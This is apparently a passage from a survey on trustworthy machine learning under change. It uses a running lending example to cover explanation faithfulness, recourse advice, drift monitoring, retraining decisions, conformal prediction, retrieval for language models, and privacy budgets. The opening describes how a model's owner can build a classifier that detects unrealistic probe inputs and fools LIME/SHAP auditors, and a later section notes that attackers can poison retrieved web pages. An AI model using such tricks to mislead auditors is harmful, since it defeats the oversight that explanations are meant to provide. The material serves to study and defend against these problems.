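Those attacks alter the input, but a model's owner can also design the model itself to mislead people who ask for explanations. LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, test a model on many altered versions of a case. SHAP, for example, replaces different combinations of inputs with values from other cases. Many of the altered versions do not resemble real cases.

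Suppose a lender wants to refuse everyone under 25 without being caught. It adds a component to its model that recognizes unrealistic applications, such as one from a 23-year-old with 19 years in the same job. The model applies the age rule to realistic applications and an ordinary debt rule to the rest. If an auditor uses LIME, which tests the model mostly on unrealistic applications, the explanation will give debt as the reason for a refusal that was based on age.

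Slack and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this general kind in 2020. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that an adversary can make such methods highlight arbitrary features without affecting the model's output. A stability test might not expose the deception, because the lender could give every young applicant the same false reason. Comparing approval rates by age on real applications would expose it, because that test does not rely on the explanation.

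### Why robust image models have clearer gradients

Saliency maps of ordinary networks often look like noise. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that maps from robust networks tend to show recognizable structures from the input image, and argues that this is a general property of highly robust networks, not only a side effect of adversarial training.

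A linear classifier shows one reason for the connection. If it decides by the sign of $w\cdot x$, its gradient is $w$, and the smallest change that reverses the decision has length

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\varphi|$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the input and the gradient. For inputs of a given size, a decision is therefore harder to reverse when the gradient points in nearly the same direction as the input, or exactly the opposite one. If the input is a photograph, such a gradient looks like the photograph or its negative.

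This benefit depends on people being able to read the input as a picture. The gradient of the lender's score is 4 for the debt ratio, 0.8 for missed payments and −0.1 for years in the job. Ana's values for these features are 0.40, 1 and 4. Making the gradient resemble her values would not help her understand the decision.

A clearer saliency map is not necessarily more faithful to the model. If an ordinary network relies on non-robust features that people can't see, a map that looks like noise may be accurate. Adversarial training makes the map clearer by changing which features the model uses, and this change can also make faces easier to reconstruct from the model.

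Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, tested adversarial training on models that used students' clicks in online courses to predict whether they would pass. Swamy trained the ordinary and adversarial versions five times each, with different random seeds. In one course, counterfactual explanations marked 18 percent of the inputs as important for the ordinary models and 5 percent for the adversarially trained ones, which were just as accurate. In some courses, the importance scores also varied less between runs for the adversarially trained models.

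Part of that improvement may be automatic, since an input that gets a score of zero in every run has no variation. The improvement did not carry over to LIME and SHAP. In a linear algebra course with only 214 students, adversarial training made the explanations from both methods more variable.

Inconsistency matters to the people who use these explanations. Swamy asked 15 learning scientists to imagine that two teaching assistants, or two equally accurate models, gave different reasons for their judgment of a student. As the disagreement grew, the participants lost trust in the models but not in the assistants, although the models and assistants had the same information.

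### Training for robustness and better explanations

Chen and colleagues add explanations to adversarial training. Their method penalizes a network if an attack changes its predictions or its saliency map. It also penalizes maps that differ from a guide to the important parts of the photograph. Hand-drawn guides are expensive, so the researchers used a grayscale copy of each photograph. This is a crude substitute because it treats bright areas, such as a white wall, as important whether or not they are.

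They measured explanations in two ways. The first test removes the highlighted region, which should greatly reduce the probability of the correct label if the region is important to the network. The second keeps only that region, which should reduce the probability very little if the region is enough for the decision. The table gives both reductions in percentage points for two of the eight photograph collections. The version without the guide still penalizes unstable maps.

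| Collection | Training | Robust accuracy | Reduction without the region (higher is better) | Reduction with only the region (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Ordinary | 38.5% | 0.5 | 38.7 |
| Caltech101 | Without the guide | 97.3% | 3.4 | 23.7 |
| Caltech101 | Full method | 98.2% | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| LabelMe | Ordinary | 4.2% | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| LabelMe | Without the guide | 55.7% | 26.3 | 8.2 |
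| LabelMe | Full method | 55.7% | 19.7 | 13.8 |

Training without the guide produced nearly all the gain in robustness. Adding the guide improved the first explanation measure in four of the eight collections and the second in two, and it improved both only in Caltech101. Even without the guide, the first measure was better than with ordinary training in seven of the eight collections. On photographs, then, training for stable predictions and stable maps often increased the highlighted regions' effect on the network's output, but pushing the maps towards a grayscale copy did not reliably improve on this.

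### Explanations under drift

Changes in the data can also make explanations less faithful. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a fraud-detection model using about 590,000 card transactions. The model, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags transactions that are separated from the others after only a few splits. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60 percent of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods.

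More than half of the inputs had shifted significantly in every later period, but statistical tests found no concept drift. Those tests may have missed a small change, since only 3 to 4 percent of the transactions were fraudulent.

Ozechi measured fidelity by replacing each explanation's five top-ranked inputs with typical values from the training period and recording how much the model's score changed. The average change was 3.5 percent in the first period and 3.2 percent in the last, a relative fall of 9.1 percent. The rankings remained similar from one period to the next, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so anyone checking only stability would have seen little change.

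The fall doesn't prove that the explanations became wrong. The top five inputs' share of total importance also fell, from 18 to 17 percent. If the model came to depend on more inputs, replacing five of them would have a smaller effect even if every explanation were correct. Ordinary monitoring would also have revealed the decline, because the model's ability to detect fraud fell much more over the same four periods.

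Ozechi then tested whether explanations from the old model still applied to updated ones. Replacing the inputs named in the old explanations had 72 to 77 percent of the effect of replacing those named in new explanations, and far more effect than replacing random inputs. The shortfall was already 25 percent in the first period and did not grow over time, which suggests that it came mostly from replacing the model, not from accumulated drift. Two isolation forests trained on the same data would also differ somewhat because their splits are random, but the study does not compare two such forests. It covers only one dataset and one type of model, but a lender that updates its model would be wise to produce new explanations too.

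### Advice that expires

An old explanation does more harm if someone has already acted on it. Suppose Ana spends a year reducing her debt ratio from 0.40 to 0.30, as the lender advised. She now has five years in her job, and her missed payment still counts. Under the old model, her estimated risk would be 18 percent and the lender would approve her. But the lender has since retrained the model on loans from a worse year, which raised the constant in its formula from −3 to −2.7. The new model estimates her risk at 23 percent, above the limit of 20, so the lender refuses her again. She would now need a debt ratio of about 0.25.

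The original advice was faithful, and Ana followed it exactly. If the lender had told her to aim for a debt ratio of 0.25 from the start, the new model would have put her risk at 19.8 percent and approved her. Robust recourse methods add such a safety margin, which here would have required Ana to cut her debt ratio by 15 points instead of 10.

A margin may not be enough if the model keeps changing. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) tested RobX, a method designed to produce advice that survives model changes, on three artificial data streams. They trained each model on 1,000 cases, produced the advice, and then updated the model as 2,000 more cases arrived. In the first stream, the true boundary between the two classes rotated.

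They also tried repairing the advice after every ten new cases. The repair moved it both towards recent cases with the desired outcome and back towards the person's original situation. The table shows how much of the advice would still have worked at the end. The ranges cover two versions of the repair.

| Data stream | Model | Original advice | Repaired advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating boundary | Logistic regression | 29% | 100% |
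| Rotating boundary | Decision tree | 35% | 97–100% |
| Sine | Logistic regression | 75% | 100% |
| Sine | Decision tree | 71% | 95–99% |
| SEA | Logistic regression | 100% | 100% |
| SEA | Decision tree | 99% | 100% |

The safety margin was enough for the mild drift in SEA but not for the rotating boundary. Repairs kept the advice up to date but often required larger changes. With logistic regression and the rotating boundary, the repaired advice was on average 0.57 away from the person's original inputs, compared with 0.50 for the original advice. A new search for the smallest change that would work found advice at a distance of 0.28, though the result was less typical of people with the desired outcome.

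These streams are simple and artificial, and repaired advice counts as a success in the test even if the person has already acted on an earlier version. For Ana, a repair would mean learning halfway through the year that her target had changed from 0.30 to 0.25. That is better than finding out when she reapplies, but she would still have to make the extra effort.

### Advice that defeats itself

Recourse can also fail because people follow it. This is a form of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose candidates for software engineering interviews. The model favors people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

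Completing a degree teaches software engineering, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of skill, and automatic tools can imitate it. If the company advises rejected applicants to become more active there, many may use such tools. Activity will then no longer predict skill in the retrained model, which may reject the people who followed the advice. A lender could cause the same problem by advising applicants to close unused credit cards, if having few cards is only a sign of careful borrowing and does not make anyone more likely to repay.

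Even advice to change a real cause can fail. In a constructed example from König and colleagues, half the applicants have a degree, and 55 percent of those are qualified. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are active. The model accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it rejects only the inactive applicants without a degree. These applicants have less autonomy, an unobserved trait that also affects whether they are qualified. If they all earn degrees, only 18 percent become qualified.

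Suppose the new training data consist of 80 percent original applicants and 20 percent rejected applicants who have since earned degrees. The share of qualified people among all degree holders is then

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5\times0.55+0.2\times0.18}{0.8\times0.5+0.2}\approx43\%$$

This is below half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one all along.

König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid after people follow it if neither the model nor the advice uses effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. Removing those inputs from the model may make it much less accurate. Under further assumptions about the unobserved causes, the model can keep them if the advice recommends changing only causes of the outcome.

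The researchers compared different kinds of advice in five simulated settings and a college admissions task. In the admissions task, retraining the model reduced acceptance by nearly 80 percent among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice. Retraining did not reduce acceptance in any setting among people who had followed advice aimed at improving their actual qualifications. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the results show what can go wrong when gaming a model is easier than improving, but not how often this happens.

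The remedy requires the lender to know which inputs are causes. It may also require more from the applicant, since earning a master's degree takes much longer than generating activity on GitHub.

### Who pays for lasting advice

Robust recourse places the burden of future model changes on the person who receives the advice. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue that this burden is also unequal. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, advice that more of the equally good models would accept must lead people to regions where favorable outcomes are more dominant in the training data. Such regions usually reflect the majority's behavior. A self-taught programmer assessed by a hiring model might therefore receive advice to get a formal degree, even if a less common path would also lead to good work.

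Ganesh and colleagues used a measure called social burden, which multiplies a group's rejection rate by the average size of the change its rejected members are advised to make. If a lender refuses 20 percent of one group and advises them to cut their debt ratios by 10 points on average, the burden is 2 points per applicant. If it refuses 40 percent of another group and advises cuts of 15 points, the burden is 6, and the gap between the groups is 4. They ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets. On most of the datasets with group information, settings whose advice more often remained valid after the model was retrained also had larger gaps in social burden.

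They propose that the lender share the cost. When it updates its model, it would train several equally good versions and use the one that honors the most past advice. If a randomly chosen version would approve Ana with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ versions would approve her is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 50 percent, ten versions raise this chance to 99.9 percent. Developers often train many versions anyway, so this may add little extra work. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 versions helped more of the advice remain valid without requiring larger changes from the people who received it.

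The formula applies to one person at a time. If every version that approves Ana refuses another returning applicant, the lender can't keep its promise to both. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that people near the decision boundary mainly benefit, and warn that lending to someone very unlikely to repay could be predatory. But a large search can also help people far from the boundary. If only 5 percent of good versions would approve a person, the chance that at least one of 100 would do so is 99.4 percent.

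The experiments also tested retraining without drift, since each dataset's old and new records came from the same source. If a recession has made borrowers like Ana riskier, there may be no equally good model that approves her. Choosing among models helps her only at this lender, while a lower debt ratio might help her with other lenders too.

A lender could instead promise to assess returning applicants, for a fixed period, with the model it used to advise them. Ana would get her loan with an estimated risk of 23 percent, and the lender would bear the cost of the extra defaults. That cost would be highest after a recession, when many returning applicants would have become riskier at the same time.

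## What monitoring, retraining and adaptation can repair

If a lender never updated its model, it would keep its promises to applicants like Ana but judge them using data from increasingly old loans. To weigh one harm against the other, the lender first has to find out whether the model has become less accurate.

### Monitoring with outcomes

The most direct monitor compares decisions with what happened afterwards. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, start from a version that tracks the model's average error since it went into service and raises an alarm when

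$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Here $U_0$ is an upper confidence limit on the error before deployment, $L_t$ is a lower limit on the average error since then, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in error the operator will tolerate. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

That caution makes the alarm slow. Suppose the lender's model is wrong on 10 percent of 2,000 held-back loans. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives an upper limit of 12.7 percent on the true error rate, with 95 percent confidence. If the lender tolerates two more percentage points, the alarm sounds only when the lower limit on the error rate in use passes 14.7 percent. Averaging over the whole period delays the alarm further. If the true error rate stays at 10 percent for two years and then jumps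 to 20, the average takes another six months to reach 12 percent, even with perfect measurement.

The outcomes may also arrive late. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), they take several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the effect of delay on a detector that raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5 percent. The detector raised an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were immediate, but never did so during the simulation when they were delayed by months to years, which the paper describes as realistic for mental health. According to *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), common methods for adapting models to drifting data have the same weakness because they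 assume that outcomes arrive immediately.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of true outcomes a monitor needs. They use a second model to guess the outcomes of many recent cases, and a small sample with known outcomes to correct the bias in those guesses. Suppose the lender's predictions differ from the guesses in 9 percent of recent cases. In the small sample, they differ from the guesses in 10 percent of cases and from the true outcomes in 14 percent. Relying on the guesses therefore understates the error rate by four points, and the corrected estimate is 13 percent. Bad guesses make this estimate noisier but don't bias it.

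In a test on increasingly noisy photographs, the new monitor received one labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The error passed the limit at step 600, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor using only the labeled images raised one at about step 800, and a monitor using only the unlabeled images never did. The researchers had allowed a high chance of a false alarm, 25 percent over the whole run.

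This approach suits a hospital that can pay specialists to check a few scans every week. It doesn't suit the lender, because no one can know today whether a new three-year loan will be repaid.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Without outcomes, the lender can compare new applications with old ones, but it will find many harmless differences. If it tests 22 inputs separately and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 68 percent of checks will produce at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also monitored 22 inputs. Alarms occurred even before any drift and were unrelated to the size of the drift, while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

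Another approach estimates the error rate from the model's own confidence. If a rule predicts that everyone will repay, its error rate is the default rate, which the method estimates as the average risk the model assigns. In the earlier examples, that average would have been right after the rival bank took salaried customers, but too low after defaults among the self-employed doubled. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* likewise objects that a widely used open-source version depends on accurate risk estimates, and that concept drift makes them inaccurate.

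Some newer monitors are designed to react only to harmful changes. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built one for tabular foundation models, which read a table of past cases and predict new ones without further training. The monitor briefly adjusts the model's final layers so that it still predicts some old cases with known outcomes correctly but changes its original predictions on the new cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, it is hard to do both, and the error on the old cases stays high. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when that error is unusually low, since this suggests that the new cases are different.

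They tried it with two such models on 14 datasets, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With the better model, the monitor caught at least 99 percent of the shifted batches in six of the seven harmful cases, and 71 percent in the other. It did worse on harmless shifts. On credit default data, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points, it raised a false alarm every time with one model and 24 percent of the time with the other. On bank marketing data, it raised a false alarm at least 98 percent of the time with both models.

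Nguyen and colleagues explain that harm depends only on whether more cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes, while their monitor reacts to movement anywhere. With the settings they used, theory limits false alarms to about 7 percent of checks, or nearly one a year for a lender that checks monthly. This limit applies only if the inputs have not changed at all and the operator fixes the settings in advance. For their main results, the researchers chose one setting using data they knew had shifted, although a fixed setting worked about as well on average.

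The method does not cover label shift or concept drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) proposes detecting concept drift without outcome data by adapting the control charts that factories use to monitor production, and reports promising results in simulations. Any such method can detect drift only if the drift changes the inputs or the model's outputs, and the slump in freelance work changed neither.

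Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, because many methods require the lender to keep old records for comparison. The monitor in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) avoids this conflict by working without the training data. Its guarantee of catching harmful changes and ignoring harmless ones again depends on assumptions about the shift.

### When to retrain

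After a monitor raises an alarm, the operator still has to decide what to do. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes recent monitors for not being connected to a response procedure. Many operators retrain on a fixed schedule, which works if the data change at a steady pace. Others retrain when a detector raises an alarm, which works if it detects harmful changes in time.

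Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the choice as a question of cost. If retraining costs $c$, each mistake costs $e$, and the model makes $N$ decisions per period, the total cost of a schedule over $T$ periods is

$$C=c\,R+eN\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_{r(t),t}$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings and $E_{r(t),t}$ is the error rate in period $t$ of the model last trained in period $r(t)$.

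In the lender's drift matrix, accuracy fell by two points for each year of a model's age. Suppose the lender makes 5,000 decisions a year, each mistake costs $1,000, and its current model is already a year behind the newest one it could train. If it never retrains, its error rate will be 2, 4, 6 and 8 points higher than necessary over the next four years, resulting in 1,000 extra mistakes. The table shows the total cost for each number of retrainings, assuming the best timing.

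| Retrainings in four years | Extra mistakes | Total if retraining costs $50,000 | Total if it costs $150,000 | Total if it costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 400 | $450,000 | $550,000 | $700,000 |
| 2 | 200 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $250,000 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 4 | 0 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |

The best number of retrainings falls from four to two to one as retraining gets more expensive. A drift detector would trigger the same number in all three cases because it ignores cost. Regol and colleagues found that detectors trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive. Their method forecasts the accuracy of present and future models from the performance of past models, of which there are usually at most 10 to 20. It consistently beat existing methods on seven datasets. It assumes that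 models will keep losing accuracy in roughly the way they have so far, which may not hold in a recession.

An operator can also base the retraining schedule on how long past models stayed accurate. Iovine and colleagues define a model's stability horizon as the time for which it keeps a chosen share of a freshly trained model's accuracy. They set the share at 60 percent and found an average horizon of 5.1 years for networks that classify land use in satellite images and were updated each year with new data. At that threshold, a model could lose up to 40 percent of a fresh model's accuracy and still count as stable. A lender would want a higher threshold, which would shorten the horizon.

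Regular updates can greatly improve a model when the new data are current. Madaan and colleagues found that a news summarization model left unchanged had about 30 percent higher perplexity on later months than one updated with more recent articles. News articles come with their summaries, so the training data are complete on the day of publication.

The lender, however, has to wait three years to learn whether a loan is repaid in full. Loans made in 2028 will not finish until 2031. If freelance work slumps in 2028, a model retrained in 2029 would learn from loans made in 2026 or earlier and would still put a self-employed applicant's risk at 20 percent. Early missed payments would give the lender some warning, unless the government had suspended payments. The online retailer described earlier had the same problem with a shorter delay. It trained its model in September 2013, when its new promotion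 had been running for eleven months. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* explains that the retailer had to leave out every customer who had joined since the launch, because it needed a full year of purchases to know who had left.

### Predicting the next model from past ones

If recent outcomes are missing, a developer might try to work out what the next model would look like from the way past models changed. Madaan and colleagues tested this idea using only data available at the time. With $\theta_t$ for the latest model's parameters, they compared three main ways of predicting the parameters for a later date:

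$$\text{merging: }\sum_i\alpha_i\theta_i\qquad\text{extrapolation: }\theta_t+\alpha(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})\qquad\text{downscaling: }\alpha\,\theta_t$$

Merging averages past models, extrapolation continues the latest change, and downscaling shrinks all the latest model's parameters by the same factor. The table shows average accuracy on data from the following three to ten years, depending on the task. The last row shows a single model trained on all the data up to that point.

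| Method | Yearbook portraits | News headlines | Scientific paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Merging | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| Downscaling | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| All data so far | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |

Merging and extrapolation did worse than the latest model on all four tasks. They also did worse in language modeling and summarization, which the researchers tested using T5 language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters.

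This is partly because very different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, a network with two units that computes $\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x)$ returns the absolute value of $x$ whether its weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, and the network then always returns zero. Extrapolating from the first set to the second gives −3 and 3, which triples the output although the task has not changed.

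Madaan and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each model from the previous one's parameters, so that successive models stayed close together. This helped all the methods, but not enough. To test whether a better step size would fix extrapolation, they used future data to choose $\alpha$ for news summarization. The best value kept changing and was often below one or even negative. A negative value means that moving the parameters backwards would have been better than continuing the trend. Merging has a simpler weakness, which is that it brings back outdated patterns from older models.

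Extrapolation did work in a simulation with a linear model whose true coefficients changed smoothly. The lender's formula is closer to this case than a deep network is. If its constant had risen steadily from −3 to −2.7, the lender could guess −2.4 for the next period. But if one bad year had caused the rise, the lender would have no reason to expect another.

Downscaling was a partial exception. It improved predictions in language modeling and news summarization, with factors of about 0.957 for the smaller T5 model and 0.988 for the larger. In a test on yearly data, it lowered the smaller model's perplexity two years ahead from 7.66 to 7.59. Madaan and colleagues found that a model's parameters grow with repeated updates, and argue that shrinking them makes the model less overconfident about the future. In the lender's formula, downscaling would pull every risk estimate slightly towards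 50 percent without changing the ranking of applicants.

On the four tasks in the table, the best factor was 1, which means no shrinking. The paper's text describes downscaling's results on these tasks as "sub-par", but they differ from the latest model's by at most 0.02 points. The gain for language models is real but small, and downscaling gives the models no new information about the world.

### Training for the worst case

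Instead of predicting one future, a developer can specify a range of possible futures and train for the worst of them. This is **distributionally robust optimization**:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{H\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim H}[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))]$$

The set $\mathcal H$ contains every distribution the developer wants to guard against, and training minimizes the model's loss under the worst of them. Adversarial training has the same structure but uses altered inputs instead of altered distributions.

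Suppose the lender thinks the default rate among the self-employed could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent. For any estimate below 50 percent, the loss is highest if the true rate is 40 percent, so robust training produces an estimate of 40 percent. With its cutoff at 20 percent, the lender would then refuse every self-employed applicant, even in years when only 20 percent of them would default. The burden of this protection falls on the groups whose future is least certain, which may be the groups a lender has served least in the past. If the set instead contains the present distributions of different groups of people, the same formula minimizes the loss for the worst-served group and can make a model fairer.

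*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* tested a version that allows for both covariate shift and concept drift. The method alters training examples to make them as difficult as possible within limits for each kind of shift, then trains on both the original and altered examples. On the retailer's later customers, the average ranking score rose from 0.659 with ordinary training to 0.689. For predicting intensive-care deaths in a region left out of training, it rose from 0.852 to 0.914. GroupDRO, an existing method that minimizes the loss in the worst of the past environments, scored 0.670 and 0.868 on the two tasks.

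The robust model beat the ordinary one by 2.4 to 3.6 points in each of the six months of customer data, but its performance was no steadier, since the two models' scores rose and fell together. GroupDRO, which prepares a model for the worst past year, is a poor strategy if the coming years are unlike that year. It did worse than both the latest model and ordinary training on all past data in every column of the table from Madaan and colleagues, by as much as 6.8 points.

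If $\mathcal H$ is too wide, the model becomes needlessly pessimistic, and if it is too narrow, it leaves out the shift that occurs. In the retail study, the size of the set was chosen by repeatedly leaving out one past environment and testing on it, which can't prepare a model for changes larger than any in its records. The method also works best with data from several regions or organizations, but according to the same article, privacy rules often restrict access to such data.

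### Prediction sets that adjust

A model can also respond to drift by admitting that it is less sure. Prediction sets, such as "repay", "default" or both, normally keep their promised coverage only if new cases resemble the old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the sets after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

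Here $\alpha$ is the share of cases in which the set is allowed to miss the truth, $\alpha_t$ is the current setting, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ produces larger sets.

Suppose the target miss rate is 10 percent, the step size is the paper's $\gamma=0.005$, and $\alpha_t$ is 0.10. A miss would lower $\alpha_t$ to $0.10+0.005\times(0.10-1)=0.0955$, making the next set slightly larger. A hit would raise it to 0.1005. Nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in ten.

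Gibbs and Candès prove that this works for any sequence of data, however it changes. After $T$ outcomes, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

For the settings above, this is $181/T$. The guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 28 percent after 1,000 outcomes, and the limit comes within one percentage point of the target after about 18,000.

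In practice, the method can do much better than that limit. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show detailed results for four stocks where sets with a fixed $\alpha$ clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets kept coverage close to 90 percent throughout, and the method also did well on the other eight stocks. The best step size depends on how fast the data change. A later method, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts without needing the size of the shift in advance.

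Stock price predictions can be checked within a day, but the lender would be adjusting this year's prediction sets to mistakes on loans from three years ago. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the sets are useful. A method that answered "repay or default" nine times in ten and gave an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90 percent coverage.

The rule also doesn't guarantee coverage within each group. If coverage is 95 percent for four-fifths of applicants and 70 percent for the rest, the average is still 90 percent. The lender could run the rule separately for each group, but it would need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the smaller group would take longer to reach its target. The rule does leave the underlying model unchanged, so explanations of the model's risk estimates remain true.

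### Giving language models current information

Language models can use new information without changes to their parameters. In retrieval, a program searches a document collection or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. A model trained in early 2026 might give the original date for the AI Act's duties on credit assessment. A search could supply the information that the EU has postponed them.

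Retrieval works only if a correct document exists, the search finds it, and the model uses it over what it learned in training. Many older pages still give the original date, so a search may only confirm the mistake. Retrieval also supplies facts more easily than it changes how a model behaves. An article about a slump in freelance work would show that self-employed borrowers are in trouble, but not how much to raise each applicant's estimated risk.

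Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 without web access, so the declines they measured do not show how much a search would have recovered. Search systems can also drift. *CAS* (2026) applies the rule from Gibbs and Candès to a search agent whose way of choosing actions keeps changing. The rule controls how often the agent's sets of answers miss the right one in the long run, but it does not correct outdated pages.

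Retrieval has mixed effects on the other principles. A model can show the sources it retrieved, which lets people check its answers. Deleting a document also removes its contents from future searches at once, while removing them from trained parameters is much harder. However, a search query may reveal personal details to another company, and an attacker can plant false information on a web page without touching the training data. The same model may also give different answers as the documents change, so an auditor needs a copy of the documents it used as well as the model.

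### Data, privacy budgets and audits

Regular updates require a steady supply of personal data. To monitor equalized odds, the lender must know each applicant's group, which it may have avoided recording to protect privacy. It also needs many cases, because error rates measured on small groups are uncertain. If only 100 minority applicants a year would default, a yearly check could easily miss a five-percentage-point change in the share of them that the model approves.

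Retraining with differential privacy uses up a privacy budget. The basic rule for combining guarantees is to add the values of $\epsilon$ from all the training runs that use the same record. Suppose the lender retrains every year on its latest five years of loans, with $\epsilon=1$ each time. Ben's loan is used in five runs, so the guarantee for all five models together has $\epsilon=5$. His record can then multiply the probability of any result by up to 148, compared with 2.7 for a single run. More careful accounting can give a smaller total, but the total still grows with each run.

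The lender could avoid this by starting each model from the previous one and training it only on the newest year's loans. Only one run would then use Ben's record, and his total would stay at 1. Madaan and colleagues updated their models in this order, though without differential privacy. But each run would have only a fifth as many loans, so the noise would make the model less accurate, especially for small groups such as farmers.

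Frequent updates also make audits go out of date. If an audit takes three months and the lender updates its model monthly, the results for January's model will arrive when April's is in use. Test results can become less useful over time even if the model stays the same. Thomas and colleagues found that, on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, the error in predicting a model's next monthly score more than doubled when the latest available result was twelve months old instead of one.

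### One retraining decision

Suppose it is the start of 2030 and the lender has used the same model since 2027. Loans made in 2026 have now finished. The lender trains a new model on some of them, tests both models on the rest, and estimates what would have happened to the people it refused. A majority group makes up 80 percent of applicants. Ten percent of the majority and 20 percent of the minority would default.

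| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy, majority | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy, minority | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Approved among those who would repay, majority | 90% | 96% |
| Approved among those who would repay, minority | 89% | 86% |
| Approved among those who would default, majority | 45% | 40% |
| Approved among those who would default, minority | 45% | 30% |

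The new model is more accurate for both groups. It would make about 240 fewer mistakes a year, saving $240,000, and retraining cost $150,000, so the lender should switch if it considers only accuracy. But the gap between the groups' approval rates grows from one percentage point to ten among people who would repay, because the new model refuses more of the minority applicants who would repay. Among people who would default, the gap grows from zero to ten points. The lender would have missed both changes if it had compared only accuracy between groups.

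The lender also has to repeat the other tests. The forged application that fooled the old model may work even better on the new one. If the new formula gives twice as much weight to years in the job, two invented years lower an applicant's score by 0.4 instead of 0.2. Because the new model has trained on new people, the lender needs a new membership inference test, using loans from the same years as the training loans that it set aside at random before training. It must add this training run's $\epsilon$ to the total for every borrower whose record it used again. It should generate new explanations and check that they match the new model. Finally, it should take every applicant whose advice is still valid, run the new model as if they had followed that advice, and count how many would be refused. It can also run the new model on recent applications to find cases that the old model got right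 and the new one gets wrong.

The lender might decide to repair the fairness gap before it switches, though each month of delay costs about $20,000 in avoidable mistakes. It could use a more lenient cutoff for the minority. If this raised approvals to 93 percent of minority applicants who would repay and 40 percent of those who would default, the gaps would shrink to three points and zero, respectively. However, about 26 percent of the additional borrowers would default, and separate cutoffs may be illegal under discrimination law. The lender would have to repeat the tests of accuracy, group error rates, forged applications and advice, because they all depend on the cutoff. It could keep the results of the membership inference test, because changing the cutoff doesn't change the model's parameters.

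The other option is to retrain the model with a fairness constraint. That would change the parameters, so the lender would have to repeat every test and use more of its privacy budget.
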